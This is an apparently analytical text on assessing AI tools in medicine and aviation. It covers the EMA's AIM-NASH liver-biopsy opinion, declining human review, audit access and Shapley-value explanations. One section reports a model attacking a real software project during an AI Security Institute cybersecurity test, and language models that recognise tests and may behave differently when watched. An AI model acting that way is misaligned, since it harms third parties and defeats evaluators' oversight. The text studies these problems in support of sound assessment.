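The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single central pathologist to score biopsies with help from AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both for enrolment and for measuring results. The tool scores four features: fat (0 to 3), inflammation within the liver's lobules (0 to 3), ballooning, or swelling of damaged liver cells (0 to 2), and fibrosis, or scarring (0 to 4). The opinion covers one model of slide scanner and the current, locked version of the software. It doesn't cover diagnosis of patients outside trials,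 for which the tool also lacked FDA clearance when Fierce Biotech reported the American decision.

#### The comparison with pathologists

In the main study, PathAI obtained three kinds of score for 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Panels of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties, set the reference score. Eight other pathologists then scored the slides unaided, with at least three reading each slide. Finally, six pathologists scored the slides with AIM-NASH, producing one final reading per slide.

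PathAI measured agreement with the reference by weighted kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weights make a two-grade disagreement count twice as much as a one-grade disagreement. PathAI aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that pathologists with the tool scored no more than a set margin, here 0.1, below pathologists without it.

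| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Pathologists with the tool met the target on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two on which unaided pathologists agreed least with the panel. The EMA also asked what would happen if missing scores were counted against the tool, and the non-inferiority result in this study still held.

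But the tool is meant to let a trial replace its panel of three with one pathologist and the software, so beating a single unaided pathologist is not quite the right test. The EMA raised this objection and looked at an earlier study in which two panels had read the same 100 biopsies. Agreement between those panels was 0.71 on fibrosis and 0.83 on fat, noticeably higher than agreement between AIM-NASH-assisted readers and their panel. PathAI replied that the studies used different slides and methods, and it ran a further analysis combining the unaided readings into a second panel. The assisted readings did slightly worse than that second panel, but within the margin, and the EMA accepted this. The analysis is reasonable evidence that the tool comes close to a panel, though PathAI ran it only after the question came up.

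The reference answer has another weakness, because PathAI chose the experts on the panels partly for their earlier work for the company and also trained the scoring model on grades from ten pathologists in its own network. If that network has habits that other liver pathologists don't share, the tool may have learned them, and sharing them with the panels would raise its measured accuracy.

#### Gaps in the test cases

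Few of the biopsies showed mild disease. Only 0.9% had no fibrosis, and 0.8% had no lobular inflammation. PathAI argued that trials rarely enrol such patients. The EMA accepted this for measuring results, but noted that mild cases do appear at screening, when a trial decides whom to admit. Assisted readers scored 0.497 at separating the two mildest stages of fibrosis from the rest, compared with 0.539 for unaided readers, and the uncertainty around that difference was too wide to meet the 0.1 margin. The tool was also better at recognising patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, whom trials usually want, but worse at excluding patients without it, so a trial that uses it would probably admit more of both suitable and unsuitable patients.

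Scanning also affected the scores. When PathAI ran the software repeatedly on the same image, it gave the same score every time. When three sites each scanned the same slides on the same model of scanner, the scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. PathAI aimed to show a rate above 85%, but only the result for ballooning was statistically significant. The tool was still much more consistent than unaided pathologists, pairs of whom agreed on only 45% to 70% of slides. The variation between scans explains why the EMA limited its opinion to one scanner and recommended that trials standardise their laboratory work.

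#### What the pathologist still does

The pathologist first checks that the slide is usable and looks for signs of other diseases, then reviews each of the four scores. In the workflow the EMA describes, the pathologist accepts a score that is within one grade of their own. If the scores differ by two grades, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands.

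During the study, pathologists differed from the tool by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two grades in fewer than 2%. The tool's score was therefore kept in nearly every case, which explains why the last two columns of the table are almost identical. The pathologist protects against blurred slides, unexpected diseases and gross errors, but hardly affects the ordinary scores.

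A phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom counted a patient as improved if fibrosis fell by one stage and the disease had not otherwise worsened, so an error of one stage can change a patient's result. Under the two-grade rule, the pathologist can't correct an error that small. The rule is reasonable, because letting every pathologist move every score by one grade would bring back much of the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. But it gives the tool more influence than the phrase "aid to a pathologist" suggests. The EMA advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use only the AI scores for slides that the pathologist rejected.

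In its much shorter account, FDA (2025), the agency bases the decision on studies in which assisted readers agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. It describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation because they review the whole slide and the tool's output before accepting or rejecting a score. This description is correct about who is accountable for the result but less informative about who determines it.

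#### How the EMA reached its conclusion

The most useful evidence for the intended use came from trials that had already finished. PathAI had AIM-NASH rescore their biopsies without a pathologist and compared the outcomes. In an early trial of resmetirom, the central pathologist found that 56% of treated patients improved on the combined activity score, against 26% on placebo. AIM-NASH's scores gave lower rates, 41% against 19%, but supported the same conclusion. In a trial of semaglutide, its scores showed a steadier increase in effect with dose, but a smaller effect at the lower doses.

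In a trial of a third drug, pegbelfermin, only the AIM-NASH scores showed a statistically significant benefit. The tool may have detected a real effect that inconsistent human scoring had hidden, or it may have found one that wasn't there. It is impossible to tell which from the biopsies alone. The EMA was reassured that the tool shifted results in both directions across the trials, which makes a systematic bias in favour of drugs less likely.

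The EMA qualified a tool with several known weaknesses because its overall performance was at least as good as current practice and a pathologist would look at every slide. It relied on monitoring to manage part of the remaining risk. PathAI plans to collect more mild cases and track how often pathologists disagree with the tool, and drug companies must document any software changes when they apply to market a medicine tested with it. The EMA also noted that a model's performance can decline as slides, scanners and patients change, and that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this.

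### When a difference matters

PathAI justified its margin of 0.1 in two ways. Researchers usually describe kappa in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" or "strong", and 0.1 is half a band. Agreement between different pairs of pathologists also varied by about 0.1. Both arguments concern the statistic and don't show how many patients a trial would wrongly admit, or how often it would reach the wrong conclusion about a drug, if the tool were worse by 0.1. The re-scored trials came closer to measuring those effects.

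The MHRA found the same gap across its second Airlock phase, and concluded that a statistically detectable change is not the same as a clinically important one. The number of cases largely determines which changes a test can detect. Suppose the CT tool's false alarm rate rises from 15.0% to 15.5%, measured on 100,000 healthy patients before and after an update. The change is statistically clear, but a radiology department might not notice five more false marks per 1,000 healthy patients. Now suppose a tool for a rare disease identifies 36 of 40 patients correctly in one year and 30 of 40 in the next. The drop isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, but if it is real, 15 more patients in every 100 get a wrong answer.

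Eye2Gene, an Airlock product that helps to identify inherited eye diseases, has few patients. Their outcomes can take years to appear and genetic tests are often inconclusive, so the developer may not know which of the tool's answers were right. An alarm that requires statistical significance might never go off. For tools like this, an assessor can ask for a lower trigger that prompts an expert to review individual cases, and accept that some reviews will find nothing wrong.

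Averages can also hide important differences between groups of patients. One question about DeepX AI, the skin lesion tool, was how to set thresholds for patients with different skin tones. If a tool finds 93% of cancers in a group that makes up 95% of patients and 70% in the remaining 5%, its overall figure is still about 92%. Averages can hide changes over time too, and a hospital may care more about the worst weeks than the average. Octopath, which analyses tissue slides for cancer, had a reported sensitivity of about 91%, with notable swings from week to week that its makers attributed to changes in the patients.

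What counts as good enough also depends on the alternative. When the Airlock's expert committee discussed automated transcription, some members wanted fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians on the other side admitted they couldn't promise better than 99% accuracy themselves. The committee considered a framework that combines how often errors happen with how serious they are. This is harder to apply than a single percentage, partly because it may only become clear later how serious an error in a note is. But it would stop a tool that makes one additional dangerous error from passing just because it makes many fewer trivial ones.

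### When people check less

A test of a human and a tool together measures how carefully people check the tool's output during the test. Study participants know that someone is watching, and many are using the tool for the first time. People may check a reliable system less closely as they get used to it, as Airlock participants suggested might happen with TORTUS, so the MHRA warns against treating human review as a fixed safety measure.

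Safety can fall sharply when reviewers catch fewer of a tool's errors. Suppose a tool makes ten serious errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch eight of them, so two reach patients. If the reviewers later catch only four, the number reaching patients triples to six, but a new test of the software would still show ten errors.

The Airlock's evidence for this decline is opinion from workshops and its expert committee, and nobody in the programme measured it over time. The concern is plausible enough for an assessor to ask how a company would notice a decline. One possible measure is how often pathologists disagree with the tool by one grade, which happened in at least 15% of cases in the AIM-NASH study. If that rate dropped to 3% in a later trial with similar slides and the same software, the most likely explanation would be that pathologists had begun to adopt the tool's score without forming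 their own. The two-grade disagreements that trigger a rejection are too rare to show such a change. PathAI's monitoring plan covers both kinds of disagreement.

A company could also slip cases with known errors into the workflow and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes those cases before they can affect a patient. This measures checking more directly than review times or edit counts do. The MHRA recommends that manufacturers monitor whether oversight remains meaningful and that approved bodies consider how to evaluate it over a product's lifetime, but it doesn't require any particular method.

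### Letting an expert accept or reject the answers

Most of the tests above compare a tool's answers with a reference. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, proposed having an expert judge the answers directly. A lead expert sends out tasks, and a random procedure gives each one to either an AI system or a human expert. The lead expert receives the answer and accepts or rejects it under written guidelines, without knowing who produced it or even that an AI is involved. The result is two acceptance rates:

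- p_S = accepted answers from the system ÷ tasks given to the system
- p_E = accepted answers from the expert ÷ tasks given to the expert

If p_S is much lower than p_E, the system is worse than the expert. If p_S is much higher, the system counts as superhuman under the framework. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the expert's answers are the reference and the lead expert accepts only answers that match them. In that case, p_E is 1 and p_S is the share of correct answers.

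The design always includes a human baseline, so an assessor doesn't fail a system for missing a standard that no human meets. It also hides which results came from the machine, which removes the bias of people who distrust machines or trust them too much. In the AIM-NASH study, the pathologists who reviewed the scores knew they came from the software, so the study had no protection against this bias. In a blind version, a lead pathologist would receive biopsy scores from AIM-NASH and a human panel in random order and judge which ones were acceptable.

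Acceptance is still only as good as the lead expert's ability to spot mistakes. Language models write fluent, confident text, so a lead expert who is short of time may accept a wrong answer. Saralajew and colleagues require that the lead expert be able to evaluate an answer, even slowly, though not necessarily to produce one. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes scientists can check by experiment. Octopath shows why this condition matters. In an Airlock workshop, its makers described it as finding 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. A lead pathologist with only the ordinary slide might have rejected many of those extra cells as errors, but could have accepted them after seeing the staining results.

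An expert and a system can also have the same acceptance rate but pose different risks. If the expert's rejected answers are all slightly imprecise and the system's include one fatal dose, the system is more dangerous, so the lead expert would need to grade the seriousness of each rejection. With only 200 tasks each, the difference between rates of 93% and 90% could be due to chance.

The paper also describes a way to test explanations. The tasks are images of numerals hidden among coloured dots, and the lead experts have a slight colour-vision deficiency, so they need time to see the numeral. Each solver names the numeral and, in one round, highlights where it is. If the highlighting is useful, lead experts should accept more correct answers within a short time limit. The researchers had not run this experiment when they published the framework. It would also be hard to hide which solver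 is the AI wherever its style is recognisable.

### Models that recognise a test

For advanced language models, inferring performance in use from test results requires the further assumption that the system behaves the same way in both. An image classifier such as the CT tool may perform worse on unfamiliar scans, but it cannot tell that an assessor is watching. A language model can detect clues in its instructions, such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient file, and write that the situation looks like a test.

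In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer models from the same developer, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether their better behaviour would carry over to real use or depended partly on their recognising the test.

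If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 0.7% limit calculated from 436 answers with no failures applies only to its behaviour under test. More questions of the same kind would lower the limit without making it more relevant to the hospital. An assessor also cannot simply discard the runs in which the model mentions a test and trust the rest, because a model may respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

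For a clinical product, the most direct remedy is to test on real work. A developer can run the system in the background on actual consultations, without affecting patient care, and have clinicians judge the output afterwards. Because the inputs come from ordinary use, they contain no clues that the system is being tested. TORTUS's makers did something similar when they compared simulated and real consultations. Testing on real work is less effective for rare emergencies and deliberate misuse, which a developer usually has to stage.

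## What assessors lose when a model is opaque

Tests cover only the cases somebody tried. With ordinary safety software, an assessor can partly make up for this by examining the program itself, but most of that examination doesn't work on a trained neural network.

### How assessors examine ordinary software

Suppose a bedside monitor is required to sound its alarm when the heart rate is above 130, the sensor is attached and nobody has muted it. The assessor traces this requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it, and then to the tests that exercise those lines. The assessor can also trace code back to the requirements, because a line that leads back to none of them may do something nobody asked for.

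An independent reviewer then reads the code. Aviation guidelines make this easier by restricting what programmers may write. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* gives the example of a ban on programs that request more memory while they run, which lets engineers calculate a program's maximum memory use in advance.

The assessor also looks at coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. For the most critical aircraft software, the guideline DO-178C requires "modified condition/decision coverage", which means the tests must make every decision in the code come out both ways and show that each condition alone can change the outcome. The alarm's three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three hold and the alarm sounds, and three in which a single condition fails and the alarm stays silent. With ten such conditions,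 there would be 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests would be enough. If tests written from the requirements never reach some piece of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

### Where this fails for a trained network

The runway-finding network has a simple requirement, to report where the runway is in a camera image. Tracing that requirement further would mean defining a runway in terms of pixel values, which nobody can do, so the trace ends at a collection of example images. Goodloe makes the same point about a program that classifies birds, whose developers may have gigabytes of pictures but have no specification of a hummingbird. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

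Code review reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Reviewers can and should confirm that the software does the network's arithmetic correctly, but the same code with different weights might recognise different objects. Even ordinary coding errors are harder to judge. If a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it, part of the network may be multiplied by zero, and the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* notes that the effect on a classification is difficult to predict.

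*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that code coverage fails because nearly every input runs the same code. A single photograph may exercise every line. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's neurons, its basic calculating units, the tests activate, which they consider more informative. Goodloe replies that such coverage is easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Goodloe is right, because a network's output depends on how its weights act together, and tests can activate every neuron without producing the combination that causes an error.

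Tests are also harder to mark, and failures are harder to repair. The alarm's requirement specifies what should happen at 131, but someone has to label each runway image by hand or generate it in a simulator, which provides the right answer but may produce an unrealistic picture. A programmer can fix a failure in the alarm by correcting a line of code, whereas the network's developers usually have to retrain it, which can change its answers on images it used to get right.

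Some networks avoid much of this problem. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance for aircraft by conventional means, so they can specify precisely what a network doing that job must and must not do. They can then test for those properties, or try to prove them mathematically for a whole range of inputs. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues found that the proof methods did not yet scale to large networks. An assessor should ask early whether any part of the function has a specification that doesn't depend on the examples. Even the runway network has a small part that does, since the runway cannot move 200 metres sideways between two camera frames.

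### Two assumptions behind ordinary testing

No one tests a braking system at every possible speed. Engineers divide the speeds into ranges and test a value or two from each. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, use the ranges 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h, so that a test at 35 also stands for 72. The assumption that makes this legitimate is the uniformity hypothesis. As *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) formalises it, for each group of tests G and any test t in G:

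program passes t ⇒ program passes every test in G

For the brakes, the assessor can check this assumption by reading the code. If the program branches only at 5, 30 and 80 km/h, then 35 and 72 take the same path through it. The assessor can't read such boundaries in a network, and inputs that look alike to people can get different answers. Delseny and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which a network classified a photograph as an ostrich after researchers added noise too faint for a person to see.

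Somebody had to search for that noise, so the result matters most where an attacker has something to gain. Another experiment, which involved no attacker, is more worrying for the CT tool. Researchers rebuilt the test sets for two standard image-recognition tasks, carefully following the original collection methods so that the new pictures would be the same kind as the old. The accuracy of leading models still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one task and by 11 to 14 on the other.

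Developers can restore a limited form of uniformity by building a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. If L is the limit on that rate, then for any two inputs x and y:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

Suppose L is 2, the tool marks a spot when its score exceeds 0.5, and one spot scores 0.9. The score would have to fall by 0.4 for the spot to lose its mark, so the tool will still mark it in any scan less than 0.2 away. One test therefore covers many cases. But the distance is usually a sum over pixels, which does not match what a radiologist means by similar. If the patient lies two centimetres further to the left, almost every pixel changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

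The other remedy is to stop assuming identical results within a group and assume only that the failure rate is the same throughout it. Wiesbrock and Großmann develop a statistical method of this kind. It describes the conditions of use by features such as a pedestrian's age and height, and derives the number of test cases from these and the likelihood of each combination. Five features with four values each give 1,024 groups. One test per group would take only 1,024 tests, but supporting a failure rate below 1% in every group takes about 300 tests without a failure in each, or about 307,000 in all. Developers will test the common or dangerous groups properly and the rest thinly, and the assessor has to judge whether they chose the right groups.

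The other assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that people who write software produce something close to the correct program, so their mistakes are small departures from it, such as typing "at least 130" for "above 130". Testers therefore know where to look. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tried to recreate real bugs through chains of small code changes and concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, although earlier studies had disagreed.

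For a trained model, the "programmer" is partly an optimisation procedure. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) argue that "close to the correct version" is poorly defined here. Developers don't want a perfect fit to the training data, because a model that has memorised its examples does worse on new ones. People do still make mistakes, such as collecting unrepresentative scans, but these aren't small, local slips, and no single scan reveals them.

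A certification expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) said that certification of critical systems has long relied on both assumptions. Without them, a network's errors are still partly predictable. The CT tool will probably miss small, faint cancers more often than large ones. But it may also miss a large one because of a pacemaker wire in the image, and no list of typical programming mistakes would have suggested testing for that.

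### Secrecy, expertise and scale

An assessor may be unable to follow a model because the company hides it, because the assessor lacks the training to understand it, or because it is too large for anyone to follow. Each cause needs a different remedy. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew much the same distinction in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016).

A company can make even a simple scoring table opaque by showing assessors only the final scores. A legal power to demand the table removes this obstacle. An assessor who has the material but lacks the expertise to understand it needs training or a specialist colleague. Scale is harder to overcome. Reading the 10 million weights of a modest network at one per second would take 116 days, and would not explain the network's behaviour.

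An assessor can distinguish these causes of opacity by asking the developer's engineers why the tool marked that scan. If they know but won't say, the cause is secrecy. If they explain but the assessor can't follow, the cause is the assessor's lack of expertise. If they don't know either, the cause is the model's scale. The question matters because a company that would rather not disclose something has an incentive to call it unknowable.

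### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which checks become possible with which access. They distinguish black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed it. They also mention help from the developer's staff. For the CT tool, the differences would look roughly like this:

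| Access to | What the assessor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Error rates on the assessor's own scans, and how the marks change when the assessor alters a scan | Failures nobody thought to try |
| Weights and internal signals | Which small changes to a scan would make the tool miss a cancer, and whether the network registers something irrelevant, such as the make of scanner | Whether the training scans were suitable |
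| Training data and documents | Where the cancer cases came from, who labelled them, and what the company's own tests found | How the network uses what it learned |
| Staff | Why the company chose a threshold or dropped a test, and which failures its engineers expect | Whatever the staff don't know |

Access to a model's weights makes the search for failures much more efficient. An assessor who sees only outputs has to alter scans by trial and error, but software that can use the weights can calculate which change to each pixel would lower the cancer score fastest, and keep adjusting the scan that way until the tool fails. An assessor with a language model's weights can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove is still there.

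Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get by querying the model. For example, an auditor could hold thousands of conversations with a model without noticing that it adapts its answers to the user's politics. If classifiers cannot predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way. It is not proof, because a better classifier might find what the first ones missed.

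*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that querying is easy to repeat, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. But the 2024 paper also states that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for language models that can recognise a test. Casper and colleagues have a stake in the question, as three of them worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models.

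For a product like the CT tool, the training data may be more useful to an assessor than the weights. Suppose that 30 of the 100 patients with cancer in the company's test also had earlier scans in the training set, and that the tool found cancer in all 30. To reach 92% overall, it must have found 62 of the other 70, so its sensitivity for new patients was about 89%. Anyone with both patient lists can find this overlap in an afternoon, and studying the weights would not show it as clearly. The AI Act's order of access, with data early and the trained model last, therefore suits this kind of product fairly well.

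Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. In a similar arrangement, more than 300 experts from about 80 countries inspect nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

#### Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

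Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered areas such as deception and offensive cybersecurity.

In late 2026, Anthropic, another developer of advanced general-purpose models, began to offer outside evaluators much wider access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company, observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories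 agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

None of this is certification, because the evaluators don't decide whether anyone may use a model, and the companies chose them and could end the arrangement. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The access does remove much of the secrecy, and talking with staff helps fill gaps in the evaluators' expertise. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands, but evaluators with the same access as the company's engineers can't explain model behaviour that those engineers can't explain.

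### Learning assurance

EASA responds to the failure of code review by asking for evidence about how developers built the model. Conventional aircraft development follows a V, in which engineers work down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests that match each stage. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, turning the whole process into a W. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes how the second V supplements the older process.

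For the runway network, the developer would first derive data requirements from the operational domain, such as how many images must show wet runways, low sun or snow at the edges. It would then show where the images came from, who labelled them and how it checked the labels. It would record the training settings in enough detail for someone to repeat the training with acceptably similar results. Next, it would test whether the network generalises, meaning that it performs on new images as it did in development, and whether it stays stable under small disturbances.

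The last stage is moving the network to the aircraft. Developers often train on powerful computers and then round the weights so that the network fits on smaller hardware. The rounded network differs slightly from the one they tested. In a 2021 project with the company Daedalean, EASA concluded that developers must show that performance guarantees still hold after this move.

Much conventional assurance already consists of evidence about process, so assessors know how to review it. Learning assurance also restores part of the trace, from a requirement to the data and training meant to satisfy it. The trace is weak between the data and the network's behaviour. An assessor can count the images of wet runways, but the count doesn't show that the network learned to find wet runways by their edges and not by the puddles. An assessor also can't count images of a condition that nobody listed, such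 as tyre rubber covering the painted markings.

It is also partly a matter of opinion how many images are enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* observes that arguments for a system's safety mix measurements with qualitative reasoning, so the level of risk they support often depends on expert judgement. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask themselves what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Otherwise, an aviation authority without machine-learning specialists could receive a complete set of training records and be unable to tell whether they are any good.

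### Is good performance enough?

An assessor could decide that a model's opacity doesn't matter. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often been wrong. London concluded that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability should count for more than an explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar practical conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), arguing that existing explanation methods cannot reassure anyone about an individual decision and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

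The best reply to the comparison with drugs is to accept it and ask for the same evidence. The manufacturer of a new drug normally has to show in randomised trials that patients who take it do better, and must then make the same molecule every time. Developers often test AI tools only on stored records, and the scanners and patients that supply a tool's inputs keep changing.

Testing a model on stored records may not be enough to show that it is safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the data it did, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they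 did well. Sending them home on the model's advice could have killed them. A test on other patients from the same records would have counted the rule as correct. The researchers had a more accurate neural network but decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others they couldn't see.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that doesn't exist, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, a model that a person can follow often does about as well as an opaque one. Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

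Rudin's position is harder to defend when the interpretable model performs worse, which is more likely with images, sound and text. Suppose a network finds 92% of lung cancers and the best interpretable model finds 85% with the same number of false alarms. Among 100,000 people screened, of whom 1,000 have cancer, the interpretable model misses 70 more cancers than the network. An assessor who insists on the interpretable model has to believe that being able to read it will prevent more harm than those missed cancers cause. It might, if someone reading the model notices an error like the asthma rule, but a clinician can also read a wrong rule and agree with it because it is plausible.

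The asthma case also suggests that a supervised hospital trial could settle the matter for a particular product. By measuring patients' outcomes, the trial can expose a pattern that holds only under existing care. The case for relying on performance is strong where such a trial is feasible and the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure. The case is weak when the runway network steers the aircraft, because nobody can fly enough hours to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Either way, an assessor loses little by asking the developer to build the best interpretable model it can and report the difference in performance. If the difference is small, the developer needs a good reason for choosing the opaque model.

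Bank supervisors face the same choice, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, proposes a compromise. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio, Fernando Restoy and Jeffery Yong note that strict explainability requirements could keep banks from using better models, and that the available explanation methods can be unstable or misleading. They suggest that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank properly assesses and manages the risks. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could limit their use to certain kinds of exposure or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

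A floor works even if no one understands the model, because it limits the damage from a wrong answer. A similar rule for the CT tool could let a hospital use its marks to add suspicious spots to a radiologist's own list but never to remove one. This would protect patients from a missed cancer only if the radiologist kept reading every scan as carefully as before.

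## How explanation methods work

Developers use explanation methods to compute facts about how a large network behaves, because they can't make the network itself readable. These facts include which parts of a scan raised the score and how small a change would have reversed the result. Different calculations can produce similar-looking results, so an assessor who sees a coloured overlay on a scan needs to know how it was produced before deciding what conclusions it supports.

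### Which inputs mattered?

#### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. One common way to calculate these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When his method is applied to a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's cancer risk from the width of a nodule and the patient's age. It predicts 10% with neither input, 30% with width alone, 20% with age alone and 60% with both. If width is added first, it contributes 20 points and age then contributes 30. If age is added first, it contributes 10 points and width then contributes 40. Shapley's rule averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which credits width with 30 points and age with 20. These credits add up to the full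 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

For a model with d inputs, the credit for input i is:

credit of i = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it (0! is 1). The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. The second is the change in the prediction when i joins the group. For A, the groups are the empty group and B alone, each with a weight of one half, so the credit is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30.

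Most models can't run with an input missing, so the developer has to supply a stand-in value. Suppose the patient is 75 and has a wide nodule, and the developer calculated the figures above using a narrow nodule and an age of 45 as stand-ins. The developer now changes the stand-in age to 65.

| | Stand-in age 45 | Stand-in age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with both stand-ins | 10% | 15% |
| With the real nodule only | 30% | 45% |
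| With the real age only | 20% | 20% |
| With both real values | 60% | 60% |
| Credit for the nodule | 30 points | 35 points |
| Credit for age | 20 points | 10 points |

The credit for age halves, although the model and the patient are the same, because the first result compares the patient with a 45-year-old and the second with a 65-year-old. Both results are correct. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a more extreme example, a model that multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. Compared with zero for both inputs, each gets half the credit. Compared with 1 for the first input and zero for the second, the second gets all of it. There may be no neutral comparison value for developers to use, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that even the choice between zero, the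 mean and the median can change the result considerably.

A developer can also average over many patients instead of using one stand-in. Drawing the missing values from the whole dataset will sometimes create impossible patients, such as one with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. Drawing only from patients who share the values already known avoids this, but may give credit to an input that the model ignores. For example, if a model uses only nodule width, and older patients tend to have wider nodules, age can get credit because knowing it changes the expected width and therefore the expected prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer. An assessor who wants to know whether a model uses the make of scanner should ask for the version that draws from the whole dataset, because it gives no credit to an input that the model ignores.

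The number of groups doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample. The best-known software for this is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, also proves that only one division of credit meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, a missing input must get none, and an input must not lose credit if its contribution grows. The proof takes the treatment of missing inputs as given, so it doesn't help an assessor choose between the two columns of the table, though a manufacturer might cite it to show that its SHAP results are objective.

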